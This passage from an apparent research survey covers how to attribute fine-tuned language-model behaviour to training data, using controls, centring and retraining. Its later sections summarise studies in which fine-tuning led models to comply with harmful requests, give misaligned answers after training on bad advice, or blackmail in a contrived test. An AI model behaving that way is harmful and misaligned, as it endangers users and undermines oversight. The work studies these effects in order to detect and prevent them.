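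Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds removes many of the chance flips. Suppose the base model gets 100 questions wrong and the fine-tuned model has an even chance of getting each one right. A single run would produce about 50 positive flips, but the model would answer only about three questions correctly in all five of a set of five runs. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time after fine-tuning would be answered correctly in all five runs 77% of the time. Yan and colleagues found something similar when they averaged the outputs of 16 networks for both the old and the new classifier. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 1.7% of the images, while the error rate fell only from 30% to 26%. Since there is usually only one base model, its chance errors have to be checked by varying the wording of the questions instead of the seed.

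Researchers can also bias the sample after they have seen the rankings, for instance by dropping flips whose top examples make no sense to them. To prevent this, they can commit to the questions, and to the wrong answer for each margin, before fine-tuning begins. Using separate questions for selection and measurement also helps. In experiments by Mitra and Mahmud, revised prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to revise and choose the prompts, but by only 5.2 points on new questions.

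Fixing the questions in advance means a study needs more of them, because many of the answers won't change. With 286 positive and 36 negative flips per 1,000 questions, a list of 200 would contain about 57 positive flips but only 7 negative ones. To get 50 negative flips, a study would need about 1,400 questions.

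## Separating task learning from generic priors

If fine-tuning changes an answer from wrong to right with every random seed, the change is unlikely to be due to chance, but the model may still have learned nothing about the question. Fine-tuning can teach a generic prior, a tendency that applies whatever the question is, and this will make some answers right. Accuracy can therefore rise through a generic prior as well as through task learning, which means learning how the answer depends on the question.

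### What fine-tuning can teach without teaching the task

The simplest generic prior is an answer format. For example, fine-tuning on the question about Peru's capital can teach the model to reply with a letter. If the base model answers the warfarin question with "The level rises" and the marking program accepts only letters, learning this format alone can produce a positive flip.

A model can also learn how often each answer is right. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two options each, A is correct for 700 of them, and the base model picks at random. If the fine-tuning set has the same imbalance, the model can learn to answer A every time, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%. About 350 answers go from wrong to right and about 150 go from right to wrong. The 350 improvements are all on questions whose answer is A, even though they look like learning. An attribution method would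 be correct to rank training examples with the answer A highly for all 350.

Common names work in a similar way when a question has no answer options. Training on biographies of French artists makes "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about where someone died, and it is correct for many French artists. Training texts that name only the answer may have this effect. Many of the texts that ranked highly for facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests were of this type.

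Finally, a model can pick up the topic or tone of its training data. After training on medical text, it may expand "MS" as "multiple sclerosis" where the base model wrote "manuscript". If the training answers are cautious, it may start answering "no" whenever someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, and this will sometimes be correct even though the answer doesn't depend on which drugs the question names.

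Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured a topic prior in 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. They ran each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then decoded these averages into tokens. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the kind of training. A model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about cakes when they added a multiple of the average difference to its activations.

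To find out why models learn this bias, the researchers replaced the activations along its direction with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them. The bias is useful during training because, when every text is about cakes, always expecting cakes lowers the loss.

Mixing one web text into the training data for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the bias considerably, but some models then learned the false facts less firmly. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace of the bias, so it is mainly a concern with single-subject datasets, such as drug questions. The same replacement could test a single flip. If the model still answered the warfarin question correctly without the bias, the bias was not necessary for that answer. Minder and colleagues tested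 the effect on predictions of whole texts, not on answers to questions.

### Six controls

| Control | Procedure | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Fine-tune again on the same questions and answers, paired at random | Format, answer frequencies, names and topic together |
| Base-rate predictor | Always give the most common answer in the fine-tuning set for that type of question | Answer frequencies |
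| Question-free input | Give the fine-tuned model the options without the question | Answer frequencies and clues in the options |
| Nearest-neighbour copying | Give the answer of the most similar training example | Copying from a lookalike |
| Held-out mechanism | Leave all examples of one mechanism out of the fine-tuning set and test on that mechanism | Gains that do not require those examples |
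| Wording-matched question | Change a few words so that a different answer is correct | Responses to vocabulary alone |

Shuffling the labels is the broadest of these controls, because it keeps everything about the dataset except the relation between questions and answers. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 77% with the real pairs and from 50% to 68% with the shuffled ones. Then 18 of the 27 points gained don't depend on correct pairing, and the other 9 do. The 9 may be an overestimate, because random pairs can also teach a model to ignore the question and so suppress knowledge it already had. Researchers can also compare attributions between the two models. If mostly the same examples rank highly for a query in both, the ranking probably reflects generic priors.

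A base-rate predictor takes almost no computation, but it covers only the frequencies someone thought to count. For example, A may be correct half the time overall but 80% of the time when the question mentions a dose, and a predictor that uses only the overall frequency would miss this.

For question-free inputs, a right answer on one two-option question means little, because guessing succeeds half the time. The margin is more informative. With $m_0$ for the base model's margin, $m_1$ for the fine-tuned model's, $q$ for the full question and $\varnothing$ for the options alone, the part of the change that depends on the question is

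$$[m_1(q)-m_0(q)]-[m_1(\varnothing)-m_0(\varnothing)]$$

Suppose the margin rises from −1.0 to 1.5 with the question and from −0.6 to 1.4 without it. The answer flips from wrong to right, but only 0.5 of the 2.5 change depends on the question. A rise of 0.5 alone would have left the margin at −0.5 and the answer wrong. This control is weak because options without a question are an unusual input, and a model may react to them in unusual ways. Substituting a different question of the same type partly avoids this problem.

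Nearest-neighbour copying is most informative when it fails. If it fails on most questions that the model gets right, the model must be doing more than repeating the closest example's answer. A correct copied answer is harder to interpret, because the nearest neighbour of the warfarin question, for example, may be the phenytoin question, which shares both its mechanism and its wording.

Holding out a mechanism tests whether the model needed examples of it. If accuracy on questions about slower removal rises just as much when the fine-tuning set contains no examples of slower removal, the gain came from something else, perhaps a generic prior, a related mechanism or an ability the base model already had. This control requires finding and removing every example of the mechanism. A search limited to drug interactions would miss the bath question, which also involves slower removal.

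Wording-matched questions take more care to write. If the second drug activates the enzyme that clears warfarin, the correct answer changes to B. But a model could get both versions right by associating "blocks" with "rises" and "activates" with "falls". A third version, in which the second drug blocks the absorption of warfarin from the gut, would expose this, because "blocks" now goes with a falling level. Giving credit only when the model answers both questions in a pair correctly also helps. A model that always answers A then scores zero instead of 50%, and random guessing scores 25%.

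### Removing generic influence from a table of scores

Generic influence also has a recognisable pattern in attribution scores, since an example that teaches a format or a common answer tends to score highly for nearly every query. Double centring is a standard statistical way to remove such a pattern. As the tutorial *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) defines it, it subtracts the row and column averages from a table and adds back the overall average. If $I_{ij}$ is the influence of training example $i$ on query $j$, the centred value is

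$$C_{ij}=I_{ij}-\bar I_{i\cdot}-\bar I_{\cdot j}+\bar I$$

where $\bar I_{i\cdot}$ is the example's average over all queries, $\bar I_{\cdot j}$ is the query's average over all examples, and $\bar I$ is the average of the whole table.

In the table below, T1 shares wording with the first query, T2 shares its mechanism, and T3 is generic.

| Training example | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Average |
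|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (wording match) | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| T2 (mechanism match) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T3 (generic) | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

For the first query, the raw order is T3, T1, T2. The centred values are

- T3: 9 − 8 − 6 + 5 = 0
- T1: 5 − 5 − 6 + 5 = −1
- T2: 4 − 2 − 6 + 5 = +1

so T2 now comes first. T3's centred values for the other two queries are also zero, which means that it had no special effect on any of them. *Scale Invariant Correspondence Analysis* (2023) notes that adding a constant to a row or column doesn't change the result of this kind of centring. If T3 had added 100 to the score of every query, its centred values would still be zero.

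Within a column, only subtracting the row averages can change the order of the examples. Subtracting the column average shifts every score in the column by the same amount, which preserves their order but makes scores comparable between queries that are easy to influence and queries that are not.

T1 drops to last place because it supports the other two queries about as much as the first. Its shared wording must therefore be something common to all three, such as a template. Centring doesn't remove words that an example shares with only one query, so a centred score still needs a wording control. If T1's scores were 8, 4 and 3, for example, it would lead for the first query with +1, ahead of T2 with 0 and T3 with −1.

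Centring can also remove the effect a study is looking for. If all three queries were about slower removal, an example that taught this mechanism could have T3's scores of 9, 7 and 8, and centring would reduce them all to close to zero. The table therefore also needs queries that share the same format and vocabulary but don't depend on the mechanism. Even then, centring favours examples that help with a single query over those that help with many. An example that scores 4 on half the queries and 0 on the rest has an average of 2, so it loses half its score on the queries it helps with.

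The method also assumes that generic effects add. Suppose the second of two queries is twice as sensitive as the first to every training example, so that one example scores 1 and 2 on the two queries and another scores 3 and 6. Neither example is specially suited to either query, but centring still leaves values of 0.5 and −0.5. Scaling the query gradients to the same length before centring would remove this difference in sensitivity.

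A centred score measures how an example's effect on one answer compares with its average effect. T1's centred score of −1 doesn't mean that it made the first answer less likely, since its raw score was 5. Judged by the raw scores, the answer still depended most on T3. Reporting each example's average next to its centred scores lets readers recover the raw scores.

### Base rates and copied records

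Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *MLE-World* how much a base-rate predictor can explain. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the records of 497,056 machine-learning programs, written by AI agents for 17 tasks. The model learned to predict a program's output without running it, including any error and the validation score, which is the program's score on held-out data. The test used 1,700 other programs for the same tasks, after a search for near-duplicates. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting a predicted score as correct if it is within 5% of the real one.

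| Predictor | Output text | Type of error, if any | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common result for the task and stage | – | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Record of the most similar training program | 28.0 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Record of the program's previous version | 22.3 | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| Random record from the same task and stage | 11.2 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.9 | 86.4 | 78.1 |

Predicting the typical validation score for each task, without looking at the program, was correct 55% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that had not trained on these records, was correct 18.6% of the time. A comparison with DeepSeek alone would suggest that fine-tuning on program records added about 60 percentage points, but the fine-tuned model beat the base-rate prediction by 23. Base rates and copying explain much less of the model's success at predicting errors, probably because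 changing one line can make a program fail for a different reason.

These results rule out copying any single record, but a predictor that combined many similar records might do better. Ko and colleagues also tested the model on 300 programs from three tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data. It predicted the output correctly for 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting the type of error (63.7% against 60.3%). Some of what the model learned seems to carry over to new tasks, perhaps through shared operations such as loading images, but much of its advantage depended on familiar tasks. Most of the programs for the new tasks failed, so this is mainly evidence about predicting failures. The main comparison also left out Qwen3.5-4B before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it which answers fine-tuning changed.

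### Testing for shortcuts

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, looked for shortcuts that are harder to count. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published AI research ideas to predict which idea in each pair did better in experiments. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. With a system that retrieves older papers, the model's accuracy rose from 51.9% before fine-tuning to 77.0% after.

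The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that always chose the first idea would therefore score zero. But the rule also makes the score before fine-tuning harder to interpret, because a model guessing at random on each order would score 25%. A model that answered consistently on 80% of pairs and was right on 65% of those would score 52%, about the same as GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from greater consistency, which is a generic improvement. Fine-tuning on the same pairs with randomly assigned winners would help show how large that part is.

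To test for shortcuts, Wen and colleagues compared the model's accuracy when a superficial feature favoured the better idea with its accuracy when the feature favoured the worse one. Whether an idea was newer made little difference, and the model had a slight bias towards longer descriptions. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the worse ideas, which barely affected accuracy. The laboratory test is the strongest of the three because it changes the feature directly, whereas newer or longer ideas may also differ from others in many other ways.

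They then had a language model propose further features that distinguished the ideas the fine-tuned model preferred from those it did not, and kept 289 for testing. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the feature favoured the better idea and 68.5% when it favoured the worse one. For 34 features, accuracy in the second case fell below 62%, the threshold for treating a feature as suspect. These included a preference for more complex ideas and a preference for more specialised ones.

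These tests make it unlikely that the model relied on any one of the features, but it could still have combined many weak ones. A model that took a majority vote of 25 independent superficial features, each favouring the better idea 57.5% of the time, would be right on about 78% of all pairs and about 71% of those where any given feature favoured the worse idea. It would pass all 289 tests with no understanding of research. This is an extreme case because real features overlap, but Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features.

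Their other evidence is suggestive. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same data raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which they take as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcuts. That is reasonable for shortcuts any model could learn, but a stronger model may find subtler ones. On 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with its baseline, the system was right 21 times. Consistent guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and always choosing the baseline would do at least as well if at least 21 of the new ideas failed.

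### Bringing out an ability the base model already had

A gain can depend on the question even though the fine-tuning examples taught the model nothing new about the subject. The base model that answered "The level rises" already had the right answer and needed only the format. Removing the question would remove this gain too, so the control can't distinguish learning the format from learning about warfarin. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the change elicitation when training makes behaviour already within the model's reach more reliable, and creation when training extends what the model can reach. The paper argues that a performance gain doesn't show which happened.

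*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives evidence that the difference matters for learning. It studies how quickly models learn the official identifiers of medical terms during fine-tuning. The strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the pretrained model had latent knowledge of a term's identifier, meaning information that was present but that the model didn't reliably give as its most likely answer. For example, if the right identifier has a probability of 5% and a wrong one has 8%, a small shift is enough to correct the answer. A right identifier with a probability of one in a million needs a much larger shift, although the model's answer counts as wrong in both cases before fine-tuning. The paper tentatively suggests that fine-tuning mostly moves probability from implausible identifiers to the correct one.

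Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes in from its training data. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

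A model's loss on a two-option question is 1 bit if it guesses and 0 bits if it is certain of the right answer. Suppose two models train on 100 such questions and end up with perfect accuracy. If one guesses on the first 5 and is then certain of every right answer, its EDL is 5 bits. If the other does the same after guessing on the first 60, its EDL is 60 bits. We would expect the lower figure if the examples only had to indicate which existing ability to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all true answers. One training example may be enough to show which kind is wanted.

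If the labels are random and equally common, the expected EDL is zero, because nothing in the training data helps with new examples. But if 90% of the random labels are A, a model that starts by giving A a probability of 50% will learn the imbalance, and its loss will fall from 1 bit to about 0.47. The EDL is then positive although there is no task to learn. Subtracting the EDL of a run with shuffled labels would correct for this. Learning the format has a similar effect early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

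Their analysis uses simplified models of learning, and a low EDL doesn't prove that an ability existed before fine-tuning. For example, Yu and colleagues invented constant functions whose values the base model couldn't have known, yet each takes only a few bits to learn. But invented facts can't show what happened with a real question about warfarin.

For real questions, researchers have to test the base model thoroughly. They can put a few examples in the prompt to show the format, ask the question in several wordings, and average the margin over different orders of the options. Sampling many answers works for open questions but not for questions with two options, since ten random guesses will almost always include the right one.

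| Test | Generic prior | Existing ability | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the question | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Fine-tune with shuffled answers | Gain remains | Part of the gain may remain | Gain disappears |
| Hold out the mechanism | Gain remains | Much of the gain may remain | Gain mostly disappears |
| Prompt the base model with examples | May succeed if the examples show the prior | Usually succeeds | Usually fails |

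Success in the last test is stronger evidence than failure, because there may be a prompt that works but that nobody has found. Wen and colleagues describe their result as "capability elicitation", but the base model stayed close to 50% even with the best of ten prompts. Training it on its own written reasoning, filtered for correct predictions, didn't help either. GPT-3.5 improved less, which suggests that prior knowledge or general ability mattered, but this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could already make these predictions.

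### New answers built on old knowledge

Many cases may lie between elicitation and new learning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, constructed such a case by replacing familiar answers with arbitrary ones. For example, in the relation between places and continents, they replaced "Europe" with "crab" and "Asia" with "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model to say that the emblem of Paris is a crab, without mentioning continents, and asked about Munich. The base model had no basis for predicting "crab", and the fine-tuning data don't contain the answer for Munich. To answer correctly, the model has to use information about Paris and Munich that it learned before fine-tuning.

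The researchers did this for 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over the possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score no better than chance. Every model learned all its training examples, but accuracy on new places or people varied widely between relations. Perfect accuracy on the training set therefore does not show that a model has learned the task.

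The best predictor of success on new cases was how accurately a linear probe, a simple classifier, could read the original answer (such as the continent) from the base model's internal state. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92 across relations, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the base model's own accuracy on the original question. The link with the probe persisted after adjusting for the base model's accuracy, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the names were in pretraining text. These results are correlations across relations, and the researchers did not test whether changing how a model represents a fact improves learning.

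They also examined the models' 37,571 errors on new cases. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The researchers compared each wrong answer with several possible sources, such as the probe's top three answers, the base model's top three and the most common answer in training. When several sources matched, they split the credit equally among them. To account for chance matches, they repeated the analysis after shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. Shuffling preserves a model's general preference for certain wrong answers but breaks the link to particular places.

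The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling. It was among the base model's own top three in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The errors therefore depended on the particular place or person, not only on a general preference, and they were closer to the information the probe could extract than to the answers the base model would have given.

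Shuffling couldn't test whether the models favored the most common answer, because that explanation predicts the same answer for every case. Its share rose from 5.0% to 6.1% after shuffling because there were fewer competing explanations. Mehri and Schütze used random wrong answers as a second baseline, which gave 1.9%. The models therefore had some generic preference for the most common answer.

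This design could also test attribution methods. The examples that should matter for Munich are those about other European places, and most of them share no distinctive words with the Munich example. However, they all have the answer "crab", so a method could find them by matching the answer alone. A fair test would need a second relation that uses "crab" for something else, such as a group of composers. It could then check whether the method ranks the European places above the composers.

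## Testing attributions by changing the data and retraining

An attribution score predicts the result of a training run that usually doesn't take place, and even an accurate score doesn't show which property of the example matters. Training on the bath question might help the model answer the warfarin question because both involve slower removal, or because of the bath question's answer letter, its length or a word that the raters overlooked. Researchers can find out by changing the training data so that these properties no longer occur together, fine-tuning the base model again and measuring its answers.

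### A retraining experiment

Suppose that fine-tuning on 10,000 examples has corrected a model's answers to a group of questions about drug levels. Raters label the examples without seeing their attribution scores, and researchers then pick three sets of 200:

- mechanism matches that share few words with the drug questions, such as the bath question
- wording matches, such as a story about warfarin that only asks how many drugs the patient takes
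- random examples

The sets should have the same answer formats, similar lengths and equal numbers of each correct letter. For each of several seeds, the researchers fine-tune the base model once on all the data and once with each set removed in turn. Removing random examples shows how much the answers change because the dataset is smaller and training is shorter.

Rewriting examples instead of removing them keeps the dataset the same size. The researchers rewrite examples that share both mechanism and wording with the drug questions, such as the one about phenytoin. For one training run, they keep most of the words but change the question so that the answer no longer depends on the rule. For another, they keep the rule but change the story to one about baths and drains. The mechanism was responsible if only the first change lowers the margins on the drug questions, and the wording was responsible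 if only the second does.

The experiment should measure margins on the flipped questions and on two kinds of control question, one sharing the flipped questions' vocabulary and the other sharing only their answer format. To avoid regression to the mean, the flipped questions should be selected using different training runs from those used to measure the margins.

| What produced the gain | Without the mechanism matches | Without the wording matches | Control questions |
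|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Margins on flipped questions fall | Same as random removal | Same as random removal |
| Shared wording | Same as random removal | Margins on flipped questions fall | Margins also change on questions with the same vocabulary |
| A generic prior | Same as random removal | Same as random removal | Margins change as little as on flipped questions |

If both removals lower the margins, the sizes of the two drops show how much each kind of match contributed.

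The experiment needs many training runs. If the average margin has a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds, five seeds per condition give a standard error of 0.32 for the difference between two conditions, and a real effect of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 50 seeds per condition. Using the same seeds in every condition helps if a seed tends to raise or lower the margins in all conditions together.

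So far this tests only the raters' labels. To test the attribution scores as well, the researchers can split each set into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. If removing the high-scoring mechanism matches does more damage than removing the low-scoring ones, the scores contain information that the labels lack.

### How redundant examples hide an effect

Removing one of many similar examples may change almost nothing, as with the 50 documents that explain one invented function, and even removing half of them can have little effect. Suppose the margin on a question starts at 0, and each of ten mechanism matches closes half of the remaining gap between the margin and 2. With all ten, the margin is 1.998. Removing five lowers it only to 1.94, a difference that would be too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Removing all ten lowers it to 0, but if the raters overlooked one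 match and left it in the data, the margin would be 1.

One kind of example can also make up for the absence of another. Suppose the margin is 1.5 if the training data include either the mechanism matches or the wording matches, and −0.5 if they include neither. Removing either set alone then has no effect, just as if the prediction came from a generic prior. The experiment therefore needs a run that removes both.

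Adding examples avoids much of this problem. In the case with ten mechanism matches, researchers could start from a dataset with none and add them back one at a time. The first would raise the margin by 1. This tests whether the examples are enough to produce the gain, and redundant examples can be enough even when a removal test shows that the model didn't need them.

Redundancy has had this effect in practice. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* is about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is fine-tuning on example responses. Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the dataset for another model, Olmo. The fine-tuned model tended to doubt that the year was really 2026 when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the ones Olmo had trained on.

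For 734 of the prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts was enough to make the model doubt the date, and using Olmo's responses for only those prompts was enough to prevent the doubt. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the model doubted the date almost as much as before. They found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

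A removal test would therefore have missed examples that can cause the behaviour by themselves. The swap, however, doesn't show how much the original responses contributed, because it removes responses that might teach the model to doubt the date and also adds others that might teach it not to.

### What filtering has achieved

Filtering worked well in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which studies direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of responses to prefer the accepted one over the rejected one. After this stage, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction about style or format, such as a limit of 50 words.

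The method attributes the change in behaviour instead of the final answer. For 150 prompts, the researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful response, and averaged the differences. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected responses pointed in the same direction. On 120 other prompts, retraining gave these results:

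| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs from the four worst of the 20 models that generated the data | 84% |

Removing the same number of pairs at random reduced the behaviour by much less than the probe's 63%. Removing pairs ranked by a gradient method or a language-model judge also reduced it by much less, though both methods reduced it more than the probe did when the researchers removed only a few pairs. The three reductions measure different things, because swapping the labels adds training against the behaviour, as rewriting does, and removing a model's output also removes harmless pairs.

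The highest-ranked pairs were mostly requests for crude comedy or sexual stories, often with detailed instructions about tone, and the accepted responses complied. One test prompt, which asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, has little vocabulary in common with these pairs, so word overlap is an unlikely explanation. The connection could be a general readiness to comply or the specific combination of a harmful request and a style instruction. Adding the average difference to the earlier model's activations made it comply only when the prompt included a style instruction, which favours the specific combination. Retraining without the harmful pairs that lack style instructions, and separately without the harmless pairs that have them, would test this more directly.

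Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had far less success. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its usual fine-tuning data, and studied seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, activations, a linear probe and a language-model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Refusals were the only behaviour for which this worked clearly better than removing random examples.

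Most surprisingly, removing 2,500 examples chosen by any of the methods didn't make the model call users' feelings valid any less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". Any of the 50 that weren't removed may have been enough to sustain the behavior. The judge's ranking may also have been worse because its instructions were to ignore the topic and look mainly for deference and reluctance to disagree.

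Rosser and Lee favour elicitation as the explanation for most of these behaviours. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced nearly all of them, some more weakly, but did not increase refusals. Refusals returned when the researchers supplemented the coding data with the examples that had ranked highest for refusal. The removal and addition tests therefore both suggest that the model learned refusal from identifiable examples.

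This explanation would also account for failed searches for a shared mechanism. If any example written in the style of an assistant can bring out a behaviour, no small group of examples is necessary, so even a perfect ranking could not find such a group. But one weakness of the experiment is that a judge considered only 49% of the briefly fine-tuned model's answers usable, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Versions that showed less of a behaviour also often gave fewer usable answers.

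The result for bold text is in doubt. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training documents and found that the model used bold as often as before. A reader who tried a quick replication replied that removing bold from the right examples does reduce the model's use of it. The reader also found bold in 69% of the base model's answers, against 29% in the original test, possibly because the questions were different. If 69% is closer to the true rate, fine-tuning changed the model's use of bold much less than the original test suggested.

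To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on bad advice in one area can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee then used each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
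|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Filtering can therefore work when the cause is a distinct group of examples. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as many misaligned answers, so the number removed doesn't fully determine the result. Either some risky examples matter more than others, or the difference comes partly from variation between training runs.

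### Influential for unknown reasons

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences among harmful examples and took more care over variation between runs. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. They computed each example's influence on the contrast between harmful and harmless answers to the same question. For each selection of examples, they removed a fifth of the data and retrained 12 times, with four initialisations and three data orders.

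Removing a random fifth of the training examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant made almost no difference, so the amount of training doesn't explain these effects.

The drop of only five percentage points understates how much the ranking matters, because the training data is redundant. In the same study, training on a random 5% of the examples produced about the full rate of misalignment, so removing a fifth leaves far more examples than the model needs. Training separate models on each tenth of the ranking showed a larger effect. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate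 about 20 points lower.

Paulo and colleagues then tried to find out what made some examples more influential than others. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing training examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing hypothesis about which property is responsible. Part of the explanation may be that the model learns the training task less well from less influential examples. After training on only the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

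The most influential examples also differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlations between most models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise is not the main reason for the differences. A causal relation or procedure that a reader can identify in an example is the same whichever model trains on it, so if shared mechanisms in that sense determined influence, the rankings should be more similar. The result fits better with influence that depends on each model's internal processing, which may include circuits but also idiosyncratic responses to wording.

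### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* investigates whether filtering gives weak results because influence scores pick the wrong examples or because filtering is the wrong way to use the scores. It studies abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. The researchers used EK-FAC on four models with one to seven billion parameters to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such questions. They then took the top and bottom 2.5%. One top example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because Alice is fictional.

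Deleting the top examples should have made abstention rarer, and doubling their weight should have made it more common. The bottom examples should have had the opposite effects. The actual effects were unstable, sometimes went the wrong way and showed no reliable advantage over random examples. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. All the runs for a model used the same data order, so reshuffling can't explain the inconsistency.

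Rewriting the responses had much larger effects. The models abstained more when the researchers kept the questions but replaced the responses with ones that abstain, and less when the new responses answered the questions. Rewriting random examples in the same way generally had less effect. The table shows results from a second test of the method, on OLMo 2 7B's refusals of harmful requests. Higher scores indicate safer behavior, and "selected" refers to the examples that ranked highest for refusal.

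| Change to 2.5% of the examples | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did slightly less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting their responses to comply with the requests reduced the HarmBench score by twice as much as rewriting random examples, but on WildJailbreak the choice of examples made almost no difference. Rewriting examples in a way that strengthened refusal also halved the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

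The selected and random examples both received new responses written in the same way, so the advantage of the selected examples must come largely from their questions rather than the wording of their responses. The selected questions at both ends of the ranking were more often unanswerable than average, as measured by a direction in the model's activations that represents unanswerability. Choosing examples by this direction alone worked about as well as choosing them by influence when the new responses were answers, but much worse when they were abstentions, perhaps because many of the examples chosen this way already had abstentions as responses. The selected questions may still share vocabulary with the 300 target questions, and the experiment had no comparison set matched for wording.

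Rewriting also tests something different from attribution. If changing an example's response can change a behaviour, the example is a good place to intervene, but the original response may not have produced the behaviour. Rewriting the response to the bath question could be a very effective way to teach a model that slower removal lowers the level, even if the model originally learned the correct rule from other examples.

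### Randomly assigning examples to mechanisms

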